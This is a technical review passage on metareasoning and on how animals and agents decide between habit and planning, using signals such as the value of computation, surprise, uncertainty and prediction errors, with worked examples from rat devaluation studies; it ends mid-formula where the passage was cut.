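# Surprise and uncertainty as triggers for replanning

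## The regress in deciding when to think, and the signals proposed to stop it

An agent that acts over time, whether an animal, a robot or a computer program, can choose its next action quickly or slowly. The fast mode relies on a habit, a stored estimate of how good each option is, or a single pass through a trained network. The slow mode includes searching a model of the world, drawing up a new plan, reasoning at length and asking for help. The slow mode often finds a better action but always uses resources, usually time, so the agent needs a way to tell when to switch to it. Working out each time whether thinking is worthwhile is itself thinking, and it uses resources too. To avoid this problem, researchers in neuroscience, robotics and machine learning have proposed triggering the slow mode with a signal that takes little computation. Most of these signals measure surprise, meaning how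 improbable an observation was under the agent's own model, or uncertainty, meaning how unsure the agent is of an estimate before it sees the outcome.

*Deciding How To Decide* (Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw, 2015), a review of research on self-control, illustrates the two ways of choosing with a rat that presses a lever for food. An experimenter pairs the food with illness, so that the rat no longer wants it, and then returns the rat to the lever. A rat that plans doesn't press, because it has learned that pressing brings the food it no longer wants. A rat with very long training may still press, because it looks up a cached value, a stored estimate of how good pressing is, instead of working out the value again from the outcome. That estimate did not change when the food became repellent. Psychologists call the two kinds of control goal-directed and habitual, and computer scientists call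 the corresponding algorithms model-based and model-free.

### What a piece of thinking is worth

Whether the rat ought to have planned depends on what planning would have gained it and what planning would have cost. Russell and Wefald (1991), in *Principles of metareasoning*, combined the two in a single quantity, the value of computation. As Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) restate it in *Learning to select computations*, it is the improvement in the decision that an agent can expect from carrying out a computation and then continuing to think as well as possible, minus the cost of all that thinking. For a single computation *c*, after which the agent must act, the definition reduces to:

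VOC(*c*) = E[max over *a* of *Q*′(*a*)] − max over *a* of *Q*(*a*) − cost(*c*)

Here *Q*(*a*) is the agent's current estimate of the value of action *a*, *Q*′(*a*) is its estimate after computation *c*, and E is an average over the possible results of *c*. The first term is the expected value of the action the agent would choose after thinking, and the second is the value of the action it would choose now. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act.

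*Reflection and action under scarce resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) had already defined a similar quantity as the net change an agent can expect in the value of its situation from a given allocation of computation. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to 1968, when Matheson borrowed it from information value theory and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed it for controlling search in chess.

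Hay and colleagues also study a simple model that illustrates the formula. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 or 0 with an unknown probability of success, and the agent considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, so its expected reward is also 0.5. The agent can simulate the uncertain action once before choosing. A simulated success, which has an even chance, raises the action's expected reward to 2/3, and the agent takes it. A simulated failure lowers the expected reward to 1/3, and the agent takes the safe action. The agent's expected reward with one simulation is therefore ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/2, or 0.583, compared with 0.5 without it. The simulation is worth running if doing so reduces the reward by less than 0.083.

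That gain comes entirely from the chance that the simulation will change the choice. If the safe payment is raised to 0.7, a single success leaves the rival behind at 2/3, so the formula gives one simulation no value. Two successes in a row, however, would lift the rival to 3/4. The chance of that is one in three, and an agent that gives up after a first failure runs one and a half simulations on average, so thinking is worthwhile as long as each simulation reduces the agent's reward by less than about 0.011. Callaway and colleagues warn that the one-step formula makes an agent deliberate too little when it takes several computations to change its mind. In their example, an emergency manager is preparing for a tornado, and one simulation of the damage to a city may be too few to justify leaving people in place, while two or more would be enough. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the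 one-step rule calls for more thinking, the best possible rule does too, so the one-step rule can stop too early but never too late.

They also prove that thinking under the best rule ends. The expected number of computations cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by the amount deducted for each computation. With a safe action worth 0.5 and a deduction of 0.01, the best rule never runs more than 22 simulations. This does not answer the worry about endless deliberation, because the proofs deduct nothing for working out whether to run a simulation.

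### The regress

The regress starts when we count the computation used to decide whether to think. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015), a paper on decision-making with limited resources, describes this regress formally.

1. An agent looks for the policy (a complete way of behaving) with the highest utility *U*, and finds that comparing all the candidates costs too much.
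2. It therefore takes the cost of the search, *C*, into account and looks for the policy with the highest *U* − *C*.
3. But *U* − *C* is just another utility function. Call it *U*′. The agent is again looking for the best of all the candidates, as it was at the start.
4. Finding the policy with the highest *U*′ has a cost too, *C*′, which *U* − *C* left out.
5. If the agent takes *C*′ into account, it has a third problem, *U*′ − *C*′, with a cost that this expression leaves out, and so on without end.

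Ortega and colleagues add that the problem at each higher level is typically harder than the one below it. They conclude that no agent can take full account of its own resources for deliberation, and that reasoning about reasoning cannot be the formal solution to the problem of limited resources. They don't conclude that such reasoning is useless.

Chess shows why deciding which search to run is harder than choosing a move. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) discusses the standard that Good called type II rationality, under which an agent maximises its expected utility with the cost of deliberation counted in. Suppose a chess program has a time limit for each move, and each step of its search looks at what follows from one more position. A type II rational program would carry out the sequence of steps that leads to the best move, among all the sequences that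 finish in time. To find that sequence, a controller inside the program has to compare possible searches, and there are many more of these than there are moves. Good proposed a fairly simple control rule for chess, which Russell and Subramanian call nearly practical and far from optimal. They think settling for such a rule is hard to justify when each decision is considered in isolation, so they turn to the design of the whole program, which has to serve for every decision the agent will meet.

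Deciding when to think raises two regress problems. In the regress of computation, the agent would have to compute without end before it acted. In the regress of justification, each rule for when to think seems to need a further reason to trust it. A rule that runs automatically stops the first regress but may not resolve the second.

In practice, researchers approximate the value of computation. Callaway and colleagues, who call the exact calculation intractable, use the fact that the value lies between two quantities that are easier to compute, the value of one more computation and the value of perfect information. Their program scores each possible computation by a weighted mix of these and the cost, and learns the weights by practice. They tested it on a question with two possible answers. The agent earned 1 for a right answer and lost 1 for a wrong one, and before answering it could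 gather up to 29 pieces of noisy evidence, each at a cost. At every cost they tried, the learned rule came within 5.19 per cent of the best possible performance. It did on average 20.3 per cent better than the one-step formula wherever the best rule gathered more than one piece. The result is encouraging, but the problem was small enough to solve exactly, and the program had first spent 500 rounds of 2,500 episodes each practising on the same kind of question, which an agent in an unfamiliar situation could not have done.

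### Average reward and controllability

Boureau and colleagues encounter the regress in psychology. To weigh the exact advantages and disadvantages of careful thought, a brain would have to do difficult computations and know every contingency of the task, even though it is weighing them to find out whether a simpler computation would do. They suggest that the brain instead uses rough quantities that it can estimate from experience, and they name two.

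An agent's recent average reward rate is a fair estimate of what it loses per second by planning, since it could have spent that time earning rewards. Suppose a rat takes two seconds to plan. In a box that yields one pellet every ten seconds, it loses about 0.2 pellets, and in a box that yields one every second, it loses about 2. The rat can estimate this loss from a running average without listing the other things it might have done.

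Controllability, the degree to which outcomes depend on the agent's actions, is used as a stand-in for the benefit of planning. It can be measured, for instance, as the difference between the reward for the best action and the average reward for a random one. If three levers give 1, 3 and 5 pellets, a careful choice yields 2 more pellets than a random one on average. If all three give 3, a careful choice gains nothing, and the rat may as well press the nearest lever. Boureau and colleagues summarize the shortcut, which they call a cartoon, as controllability minus average reward. With the unequal levers, this makes planning worth 1.8 pellets in the poor box and nothing in the rich one.

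They acknowledge that the cost estimate treats thinking as all or nothing, so it does not directly fit cases where an agent can give a task a little more or less of its working memory. It also ignores effort that brings benefits later, such as training an employee who is currently doing badly. The benefit estimate compares planning with a random choice, but an established habit usually does much better than that. A rat whose habit already takes it to the lever that gives 5 pellets gains nothing by planning, yet controllability is still 2 pellets.

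A more serious limit is that both quantities are averages over an environment, so they change slowly and are about the same for one lever press as for the next. They could set an agent's general readiness to think, and Boureau and colleagues use them this way to explain why people and animals give up after long experience of situations they cannot influence. But they cannot identify the particular press on which thought would have helped. Boureau and colleagues note that uncertainty about the value of a particular action also seems to affect decisions about how to decide, and they suggest that the averages might serve as starting points that more specific quantities refine.

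### What a trigger adds

A trigger consists of a signal *z* and a threshold *k*. The agent switches to the slow mode when *z* exceeds *k* and otherwise leaves the choice to the fast policy.

Surprise and uncertainty are attractive signals because the agent often has them already. An animal or program that learns by predicting must compare each prediction with what follows, because it learns from the difference. A network that chooses among actions by giving each a probability also produces, in the same pass, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. The agent can then decide whether to think by comparing the signal with a threshold, without further deliberation.

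The value of computation depends on what thinking is likely to find and on the time and other resources it uses, but the rule includes neither. Whoever sets the threshold *k* has to account for both, which is itself a hard problem, and has to rely on the signal *z* tending to be high when thinking would help. Whether the rule ends the regress or only moves it into the choice of *z* and *k* is disputed.

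### The signals and their formulas

Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, count 18 mathematical definitions of surprise in neuroscience and neighbouring fields, and uncertainty also has several. The table gives the definitions of both that matter most as triggers. The agent takes action *a* in state *s*, receives reward *r* and arrives in state *s*′, to which its model had given probability *p*. θ is whatever the agent is trying to estimate, such as the success rate of an action, and *b*(θ) and *b*′(θ) are its beliefs about θ before and after the latest observation.

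| Signal | Formula | When the agent has it |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise (Shannon surprise) | −log₂ *p* | After acting |
| State prediction error | 1 − *p* | After acting |
| Reward prediction error | *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*) | After acting |
| Bayesian surprise | sum over θ of *b*(θ) × log₂[*b*(θ) / *b*′(θ)] | After acting and updating the belief |
| Posterior variance | average under *b* of (θ − mean of θ)² | Before acting |
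| Ensemble disagreement | average over the members of (member's prediction − mean prediction)² | Before acting |
| Entropy | −sum over *i* of *pᵢ* × log₂ *pᵢ* | Before acting |
| Distance from the training data | smallest ‖φ(*x*) − φ(*xᵢ*)‖ over the training inputs *xᵢ* | Before acting |

A signal that comes after acting arrives between one action and the next. It can stop an agent from continuing a failing plan, but it comes too late to prevent the action that produced it. This matters little when a program plays a board game against itself, but it matters a great deal when a robot is at the top of a staircase, where one wrong step can cause a fall.

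Surprise and the state prediction error are the same measure on two scales. Modirshanechi and colleagues show that one is always a strictly increasing function of the other. A surprise of 2 bits corresponds to a state prediction error of 0.75, so a threshold at either value switches on the slow mode at the same moments. Many robots predict a position or a speed, so the natural signal for them is the size of the error. If the model predicts with a bell curve of constant width, the squared error also rises and falls with surprise. If the width varies, the two no longer always rise and fall together, because an error of one metre is unremarkable when the predicted scatter is two metres but very surprising when it is a centimetre.

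The reward prediction error, *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*), is the difference between what the agent got and what its cached value led it to expect. Here *r* is the reward, *V*(*s*′) is the value of the state the agent reached, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the cached value of the action it took. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The error is negative when the outcome is worse than expected. Modirshanechi and colleagues treat its absolute size as a measure of surprise about reward, not about which state the agent reached.

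Bayesian surprise measures how far an observation moves the agent's belief. Someone who knows that a coin is fair registers one bit of Shannon surprise at every toss but no Bayesian surprise, since the outcome doesn't change their belief about the coin. Bayesian surprise is useful in a trigger because an agent that stopped to think at every improbable event would waste time on pure chance. However, the agent must maintain a full belief about θ, whereas Shannon surprise needs only a single probability. A related measure, the Bayes factor surprise, divides the probability of the observation under the agent's initial belief by its probability under the current belief. Modirshanechi and colleagues use it to calculate how strongly an agent should suspect that the world has changed, and therefore how much weight it should give to restarting its estimate.

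Posterior variance measures how spread out a belief is before the outcome arrives. In the model of Hay and colleagues, an agent that has simulated an action *n* times, with *s* successes and *f* failures, estimates its success rate at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), and the variance of the estimate is (*s* + 1)(*f* + 1) / [(*n* + 2)²(*n* + 3)]. That is 0.083 before any simulation and 0.011 after nine successes and one failure. A high variance shows that there is something to learn, but not that learning it is worthwhile. In another example from Hay and colleagues, one action has a reward of −1.5 or 1.5 and another has a reward of 0.25 or 1.75, each with equal probability, and the agent can find out either reward in advance for a deduction of 0.2. The first action has four times the variance of the second. Although these variances stay the same, the agent does better to look into the second action first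 when a third action has a known reward of 1, and the first action first when that known reward is 0.

To measure ensemble disagreement, a designer trains several networks on the same data from different random starting points and compares their predictions. The predictions tend to agree only where the data determined the answer. Each extra network adds one pass, so the signal takes little compute only compared with a slow mode that takes much more.

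Entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution spreads over its possibilities, so its meaning as a signal depends on which distribution is used. The entropy of the predicted next state is the surprise the agent should expect on average, so it forecasts the signal in the first row of the table. The entropy of a fast policy's distribution over actions, or of a language model's distribution over the next word, measures the fast system's uncertainty about its own output. Modirshanechi and colleagues use the negative entropy of the belief about θ as a definition of confidence. The entropy of this belief can fall while the entropy of the outcome stays the same. For example, the next toss of a fair coin always has an entropy of one bit, but the entropy of an observer's belief about the coin's fairness shrinks with every toss.

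The distance from the training data depends only on the input *x*, not on any prediction about it. The function φ turns the input into a list of numbers, usually the activations in one layer of the trained network, and the agent measures how far that list is from the nearest one produced in training. Of all these signals, this one comes closest to directly measuring novelty, meaning how unlike past experience a situation is, whether or not the agent registers it. Engineers use it to catch out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. Its accuracy depends on φ, which may give nearly the same numbers to two situations that differ in the one respect that matters.

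### A worked example

Suppose an agent is about to take a familiar action, and its model assigns probability 0.9 to next state A and 0.1 to next state B. The agent values A and B equally and expects the same immediate reward either way. It takes the action and reaches B.

Before the action, the entropy of the predicted state was low, at 0.47 bits. Afterwards, the surprise is −log₂ 0.1, or 3.3 bits, and the state prediction error is 1 − 0.1, or 0.9, close to its maximum of 1. The reward prediction error is zero, because the agent received the reward it expected and arrived in a state exactly as good as the one it expected. A trigger with a threshold of 2 bits of surprise therefore switches the slow mode on, while a trigger based on reward prediction error does not, whatever its threshold.

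Bayesian surprise depends on how much experience the agent's estimate of 0.9 is based on. Suppose one agent has taken the action 8 times and reached A every time, while another has taken it 98 times, reaching A 89 times and B 9 times. By the counting rule of Hay and colleagues, both estimate the probability of A at 0.9, so both have a Shannon surprise of 3.3 bits if the action next leads to B. The Bayesian surprise is 0.76 bits for the less experienced agent, whose estimate for B rises from 10 to 18 per cent, and 0.07 bits for the more experienced agent, whose estimate rises from 10 to 11. Before B occurred, the posterior variance already differed between the agents, at 0.0082 and 0.0009 respectively, while the entropy of the predicted state was the same. The Bayes factor surprise is also the same for both, because an agent starting from scratch would give B a probability of 0.5, five times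 the present estimate of 0.1. An agent that expects the world to change abruptly on one step in fifty should then put about 9 per cent of its weight on starting the estimate afresh.

Which trigger worked better depends on what the agent was going to do next. If it has a good cached value for every action available in B, thinking is unlikely to change its choice, so the value of computation is close to zero even though the surprise is 3.3 bits. If it was following a fixed sequence of moves planned for A, the next move may be wrong in B, and it needs a new plan even though it has lost no reward so far. Conversely, if A occurs as expected but the reward there is 0 when the agent expected 1, the surprise about the state is 0.15 bits and the state prediction error is 0.1, while the reward prediction error is −1. In that case, only the trigger based on reward prediction error switches on the slow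 mode.

Neither surprise nor uncertainty would have made the rat replan before it pressed the lever. Any surprise came earlier, when the food made it ill. Back at the lever, it had made no new prediction that could fail, and long training had left it with little uncertainty about the value of pressing. Planning would still have spared it the effort of working for food it did not want.

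## Choosing between habit and planning by how uncertain each estimate is

Lever-pressing experiments with rats show when an animal plans and when it acts from habit, and much of the theory about switching between the two began as an attempt to explain these results.

### The devaluation experiments

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) reviews devaluation experiments, in which a rat may keep pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. To get the food, the rat has to press the lever and then enter the food magazine, the compartment where the pellet arrives. Some experimenters devalue the food by pairing it with illness, and others let the rat eat its fill. They then compare the rat's pressing with that of a rat whose food kept its value. No food arrives during this test, so the rat can't learn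 anything new about the result of pressing.

Devaluing the food sharply reduces a rat's lever pressing after moderate training but makes no significant difference after extensive training, with two exceptions. A rat that can press a lever for one food or pull a chain for another still responds to devaluation after extensive training. Devaluation also still affects the action closest to the reward, so a rat that presses as much as ever may enter the food magazine less. The evidence for this second exception is weaker. In the experiment that Daw and colleagues reproduce, the difference in magazine entries was significant only when the researchers pooled the control rats with two groups that had brain lesions, and few other studies report magazine entries after long training.

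Lesions can remove either kind of control while leaving the other working. Rats that lose the dopamine supply to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain associated with habits, still respond to devaluation after long training. Rats with damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex, which is associated with planning, ignore devaluation even after moderate training. Daw and colleagues conclude that the brain has two controllers that learn the same task separately. The brain therefore needs arbitration, a way to settle which one chooses the action.

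### Two learners that estimate their own error

In the model, both controllers estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the probability that action *a* in state *s* will eventually lead to a reward. The planner does this by tree search. From experience it learns *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), the probability that the action leads to state *s*′, and *R*(*s*), the probability of a reward in each final state. It then works out the value of an action by following the possible consequences:

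*Q*(*s*, *a*) = sum over *s*′ of *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) × [max over *a*′ of *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

At a final state, *Q* is *R*(*s*). To value a lever press, the planner searches two steps ahead, from the press to the delivered pellet and from the pellet to eating it. If the rat learns that the food is bad, *R* falls, and the next search gives pressing a lower value.

The habit controller is a cache of values. After every step, it adjusts the value of the action just taken towards the value stored for the next state, a method called bootstrapping. A change at the end of the sequence therefore affects the value of the lever press only after the rat has gone through the sequence again.

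Standard versions of both methods estimate each *Q* as a single number. Daw and colleagues use Bayesian versions, which produce a probability distribution over the possible values of *Q*. The planner keeps a distribution over the trees that might describe the task and searches them to compute a distribution over *Q*. The cache stores a distribution for each *Q* and updates it to be consistent with the distributions stored for later states. Each controller's uncertainty is the posterior variance, which reflects limited knowledge of *Q* rather than randomness in the outcomes.

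The results depend on two further assumptions. First, the task may change, so older observations gradually count for less, and neither variance ever falls to zero. Second, a realistic tree is too big to search completely, so a brain would have to skip some branches. Daw and colleagues represent the resulting error as noise that adds to the variance at every step of the search. Looking up a cached value adds almost no such noise.

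The arbitration rule compares the two variances separately for each action. If the planner's variance is smaller, the action's value *Q* is the mean of the planner's distribution, and otherwise it is the mean of the cache's. The agent then chooses each action with a probability proportional to *e*^(β*Q*), so a larger β makes it choose the action with the highest *Q* more often.

### Why the cache wins for a distant, overtrained action

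Daw and colleagues simulated up to 100 rewarded trials and averaged the results over 250 runs. The planner and the cache started with equal uncertainty, but the planner was more certain early in training. A single observation immediately changes the planner's estimates for every action that could lead to the observed state, while the cache passes the information back one stage at a time.

As training went on, the variances of the planner's and the cache's estimates both fell and then levelled off. For entering the magazine, the planner's variance stayed lower throughout. For pressing the lever, the planner had to search one step further, which added noise, and the cache ended up with the smaller variance.

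The table illustrates this with invented numbers. In it, the planner's variance is a part due to limited data plus 0.003 for each step of search, whereas Daw and colleagues computed the variance from the full Bayesian equations. In the last row, the rat divides its experience between two actions, so each variance due to limited data is twice as large.

| Action and training | Planner: limited data | Planner: search noise | Planner: total | Cache: total | Value comes from |
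|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever, early | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.026 | 0.035 | Planner |
| Magazine, late | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.009 | Planner |
| Lever, late | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.009 | Cache |
| Lever, late, with two actions and two foods | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.014 | 0.018 | Planner |

The full simulations gave the same pattern and reproduced all four behavioural results. The simulated rat responded to devaluation whenever the planner supplied the value and ignored it whenever the cache did. The model explains these results without treating habit as irrational, because the agent always uses the estimate it expects to be more accurate.

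Daw and colleagues aimed to explain the pattern of results, not to match response rates. Their explanation also depends on noise in the planner's search, which they assumed rather than measured. Without this noise, the planner's estimates would stay more certain than the habit system's however long training lasted, because the planner makes better use of the same data.

Daw and colleagues predicted that a demanding second task would discourage planning. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describe an experiment by Otto and colleagues in which people played a two-stage game for money and, on some trials, also had to remember two numbers. On those trials their choices showed almost no sign of planning. This supports the prediction, but any theory in which planning uses limited mental resources would make the same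 one. Daw and colleagues also predicted that unexpected changes in a task would favour planning, because they make relevant data scarce. Simon and Daw later found, using theory and simulation, that a cache is at its greatest disadvantage when rewards change often but contain little noise.

### Trust without a saving of effort

The rule settles which estimate to trust, but it doesn't save the effort of planning. It needs the planner's variance, and the planner gets its distribution over *Q* by searching the tree. The agent has therefore already done the search by the time it can compare that variance with the cache's. If the cache turns out to be more certain, the agent ignores the planner's answer.

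Daw and colleagues expect activity in the brain areas belonging to each controller to reflect that controller's preferences even when the other is directing behaviour, which means that both must be working. In a short summary of the theory, *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and striatal systems for behavioural control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan point out that planning time grows exponentially with the depth of the search. In the simulations, however, a longer search makes the planner less accurate without slowing the rat.

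Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, object that the planner in this model "ceaselessly searches", whichever system is in control. The model therefore predicts that a rat takes as long to decide after extensive training as it did at the start. But early in training, rats in a maze stop where the path divides and turn their heads towards each option in turn, and with practice they do this much less. Keramati and colleagues add that, as people master a movement, activity shifts from the prefrontal cortex and caudate nucleus to the motor cortices and putamen.

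In *The Mixed Instrumental Controller*, Pezzulo, Rigoli and Chersi (2013) make a similar criticism using recordings from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation. When a rat pauses at a junction, cells that normally fire at particular places fire in the order they would if the rat were running down one of the paths ahead. These forward sweeps disappear once the route becomes a habit. Pezzulo and colleagues assume that the sweeps are a sign of planning. If so, a model in which the planner runs before every decision can't explain why they stop.

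Daw and colleagues (2005) also suggest a version that would save effort. At each stage of the search, an agent could compare the uncertainties and then either expand the tree further or use the cached value of the state it had reached. This decision would weigh the time or calories used by further search against the benefit of more accurate values. They did not simulate this version, but they expected the main features of their account to survive. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016) later combined depth-limited planning with cached values in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*. To decide at each stage whether further search is worthwhile, however, the agent has to predict what the next step will achieve before taking it, so it needs an estimate of the value of computation.

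### Using only the cache's uncertainty

Keramati and colleagues solve the timing problem by leaving the planner out of the decision about whether to plan. The cache already stores a mean and a variance for the value of each action, and the agent uses them to estimate how much its choice would improve if it knew an action's exact value. This is the value of perfect information (VPI), which Dearden, Friedman and Russell had proposed for deciding when a learning program should try an unfamiliar action.

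Knowing an action's exact value can change the choice in two ways. The action that looked best may turn out to be worse than the runner-up, or an action that looked inferior may turn out to be better than the apparent best. In either case, the gain is the difference between the two values, and VPI is the average gain over all the values that the cache considers possible. If the cache's belief is a bell curve, this average is:

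VPI(*a*) = σ × φ(*d*/σ) − *d* × Φ(−*d*/σ)

σ is the standard deviation of the cached distribution over action *a*'s value, and *d* is the difference between the mean value of *a* and that of the best alternative. φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point.

The agent weighs VPI against the reward it loses while planning, which it estimates from its average reward rate, as in the shortcut of Boureau and colleagues. If *R̄* is the recent average reward per unit of time and τ is the time that planning takes, the agent plans for action *a* when:

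VPI(*a*) > *R̄* × τ

The rule follows from comparing the expected total future reward of acting now with that of planning first. Acting now gives *Q*. Planning first gives *Q* + VPI, but delays it by τ, so the total is multiplied by γ^τ, where γ is the discount factor. Planning is better when VPI exceeds *Q* × (γ^(−τ) − 1). When γ is close to 1, *Q* is approximately *R̄*/(1 − γ) and the term in parentheses is approximately τ × (1 − γ), so the threshold is approximately *R̄* × τ.

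Suppose the average reward is 0.1 per time step and planning takes 0.2 of a step, so the agent forgoes 0.02 of reward by planning. Early in training, the cached values are 0.6 for pressing the lever and 0.5 for entering the magazine, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The value of perfect information (VPI) is 0.040, which is more than 0.02, so the agent plans. Later, the values are 0.9 and 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.1. VPI is now below one millionth, so the agent acts from habit. If the agent instead has two levers that are both worth 0.9, with the same standard deviation of 0.1, VPI is 0.040 and the agent keeps planning.

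In the model of Keramati and colleagues, an agent facing the equal levers plans because its cached values don't show which is better. Daw and colleagues explain the same behaviour by how little data the agent has for each action. Both explanations fit an experiment in which rats could press one lever for pellets or another for sugar solution, which they valued equally. The rats still responded to devaluation after extensive training. The theories disagree when one lever is clearly better. Keramati and colleagues predict that the rat will eventually form a habit, because it needs no further information to choose. On their reading, the model of Daw and colleagues predicts continued planning. In 2011, Keramati and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested this.

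They simulated the single-lever experiment with 40 and with 240 training trials. After 40 trials, VPI was still higher than the loss from planning, and when the food lost its value, the simulated rat's probability of pressing immediately fell to 50 per cent, the same as for the other action. With longer training, the time spent planning dropped to zero after almost 100 trials, and devaluation at trial 240 had no immediate effect. Viejo, Girard and Khamassi replicated these results in a reference implementation, which confirms that the model behaves as described but not that rats work this way.

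The model also predicts that the overtrained rat will eventually begin to plan again. Because the test provides no food, the average reward gradually falls, and so does the difference between the two cached values, until VPI exceeds the loss from planning. The rat's decisions should therefore become slower some time after devaluation, whereas a moderately trained rat should take the same time to decide before and after.

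Human reaction times are broadly consistent with the model. In one experiment, people learned by trial and error whether to touch a screen when they saw each of two symbols, and then the experimenters reversed the rule without warning. People took longer to start moving while they were searching for the rule than after they had found it. The movement itself took the same time, which suggests the extra time went into deciding. The model also predicts that people take longer to respond when there are more options, and that practice removes this effect, as experiments have found. However, it predicts that response time increases linearly with the number of options, while the measured increase is logarithmic.

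### What if the planner is ignorant too?

Keramati and colleagues assume that the planner knows the exact value of every action. This lets them use the value of perfect information, which is otherwise only an upper limit on what planning can gain. The assumption is only approximate in their own simulations, where the planner searches at most three steps ahead and then uses a cached value.

The rule fails most clearly at the start of an unfamiliar task. The cache is very uncertain, so VPI is high and the agent plans, but the planner hasn't learned the task yet either. Keramati and colleagues admit that the agent then wastes time it could have spent trying things out. They reply that the planner learns quickly, and that in everyday situations an animal can often see the layout of its surroundings, or a person can be told the rules. But instructions can create the opposite problem. Telling a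 person that the rules have changed makes planning more useful but leaves the cache's values and uncertainties the same, so the rule doesn't respond. The same happens when illness makes a rat's food repellent.

The two theories also differ on whether the planner's uncertainty matters, and Keramati and colleagues propose an experiment to test this. A rat first learns, with moderate training, to find food in one arm of a T-shaped maze. The experimenter then places it in that arm a few times, with the food arriving at random or not at all. This makes the planner less certain about the arm but does not change the cache, since the rat never chooses where to turn. In the test, the rat starts from the opposite end of the maze. If it plans, it will go to the same place, and if it relies on habit, it will make the same turn and end up in the other arm. Keramati and colleagues predict that it will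 still plan. If it relied on habit instead, they say, their model would be false and the account of Daw and colleagues would gain support.

### Planning in variable amounts

Pezzulo and colleagues also use the cache's uncertainty to decide when to plan, but their planner makes estimates of limited accuracy and can do more or less work. For a choice between two actions, they define the value of information for the first as:

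VoI = *C* / (|*Q*₁ − *Q*₂| + ε)

*C* is the cache's uncertainty about the first action, *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are the two cached values, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The agent plans when VoI is above a fixed threshold of 0.5. If the two values are 5 apart, it plans when *C* exceeds 2.5, and if they are 2 apart, it plans when *C* exceeds 1.

If VoI passes the threshold, the agent simulates the action 3*C* times, so it runs more simulations when it is less certain. When *C* is below 3, it simulates only one step and then uses the cached value of the state it reaches. It then takes a weighted average of the simulated results and the old cached value, so planning refines the habit's estimate rather than replacing it.

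Pezzulo and colleagues tested the model in a maze with two successive left-or-right turns. With a single reward of 5 at one end and little random variation, the agent ran fewer and shorter simulations, then stopped. When the reward moved to another end after 50 trials, the cache's uncertainty rose and the agent began simulating again. The agent kept simulating throughout in a maze where the best route to the left gave a total of 3, the best to the right gave 5, and random variation was large.

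The formula avoids assuming a perfect planner, but it works poorly when two options are equally good. With ε set at 0.0001, an uncertainty of just over 0.00005 is enough to start planning. An agent that is almost sure two actions have the same value would therefore keep simulating them, although it could gain almost nothing. In the formula of Keramati and colleagues, VPI for equal options is about 0.4 × σ, so it shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. Pezzulo and colleagues acknowledge that their method is a simplification that ignores the actions' absolute values and uses a fixed cost.

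Kool and colleagues object that working out the value of information before each decision brings back the regress. This objection is weaker against Keramati and colleagues than it first appears, because their formula needs only a few arithmetic operations on numbers already in the cache. Keramati and colleagues concede that keeping those numbers up to date takes much more work, but the agent does this after it has acted, so it doesn't delay the decision. The updating still uses resources that *R̄* × τ doesn't include.

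A second objection comes from an experiment in which Kool and colleagues varied the money at stake from trial to trial. When the rewards were five times as large, people planned more in a game where planning earned more, but not in a similar game where it brought no advantage. The variance rule of Daw and colleagues can't explain this, because multiplying the rewards doesn't make either controller more accurate. Kool and colleagues think the other two models can't readily explain it either, since these also depend on the cache's uncertainty. VPI would be five times as large if the agent multiplied its cached values and their standard deviations by five when it saw the higher stakes, but neither model includes this step.

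## Choosing between habit and planning by recent prediction errors

The rule of Daw and colleagues compares two variances, and the agent can get the planner's variance only by planning. A method that needs less computation is to trust each controller more if its recent predictions have been close to what happened. Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning*, built a model on this idea and tested it on people who played a game in a brain scanner. The model keeps a running score for each controller, called its reliability. Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, extended the model to harder tasks. They explain that the score has to be simple because, if arbitration took much computation, it would cancel out whatever computation the agent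 saved by acting from habit.

### From prediction errors to a weight

The model has three layers: learning, reliability and competition.

In the learning layer, the planner stores the probability that each action leads to each next state. After every move, it raises the probability of the state it reached by a fixed fraction of the state prediction error and scales the others down. With a fraction of 0.2, a state that had a probability of 0.5 rises to 0.6, and the combined probability of the other states falls to 0.4. The habit learner adjusts the cached value of its last action by a fraction of the reward prediction error.

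The reliability layer turns these errors into scores. For the habit learner, it keeps a running average of the size of the reward prediction error, ignoring its sign. If the average is 0.2, the latest error is 0.9, and the average moves a tenth of the way towards each new error, it rises to 0.27. The lower the average, the higher the habit learner's reliability. For the planner, as Kim and Lee (2025) explain in *Prefrontal meta-control incorporating mental simulation enhances the adaptivity of reinforcement learning agents*, the model sorts state prediction errors by whether they fall within a small tolerance of zero. It keeps a probability distribution over how often each kind of error occurs, and calculates the planner's reliability from the distribution's mean and variance.

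The competition layer uses the two scores to set a weight *P*, the share of control that goes to the planner. Kim and colleagues write its rate of change as:

change in *P* = α × (1 − *P*) − β × *P*

α is the rate at which control moves from habit to planning, so it multiplies the share that habit still has. β is the rate at which control moves back. Each rate falls as the reliability of the controller that would lose control rises. For α, the formula is:

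α = *A* / (1 + *e*^(*Bx*))

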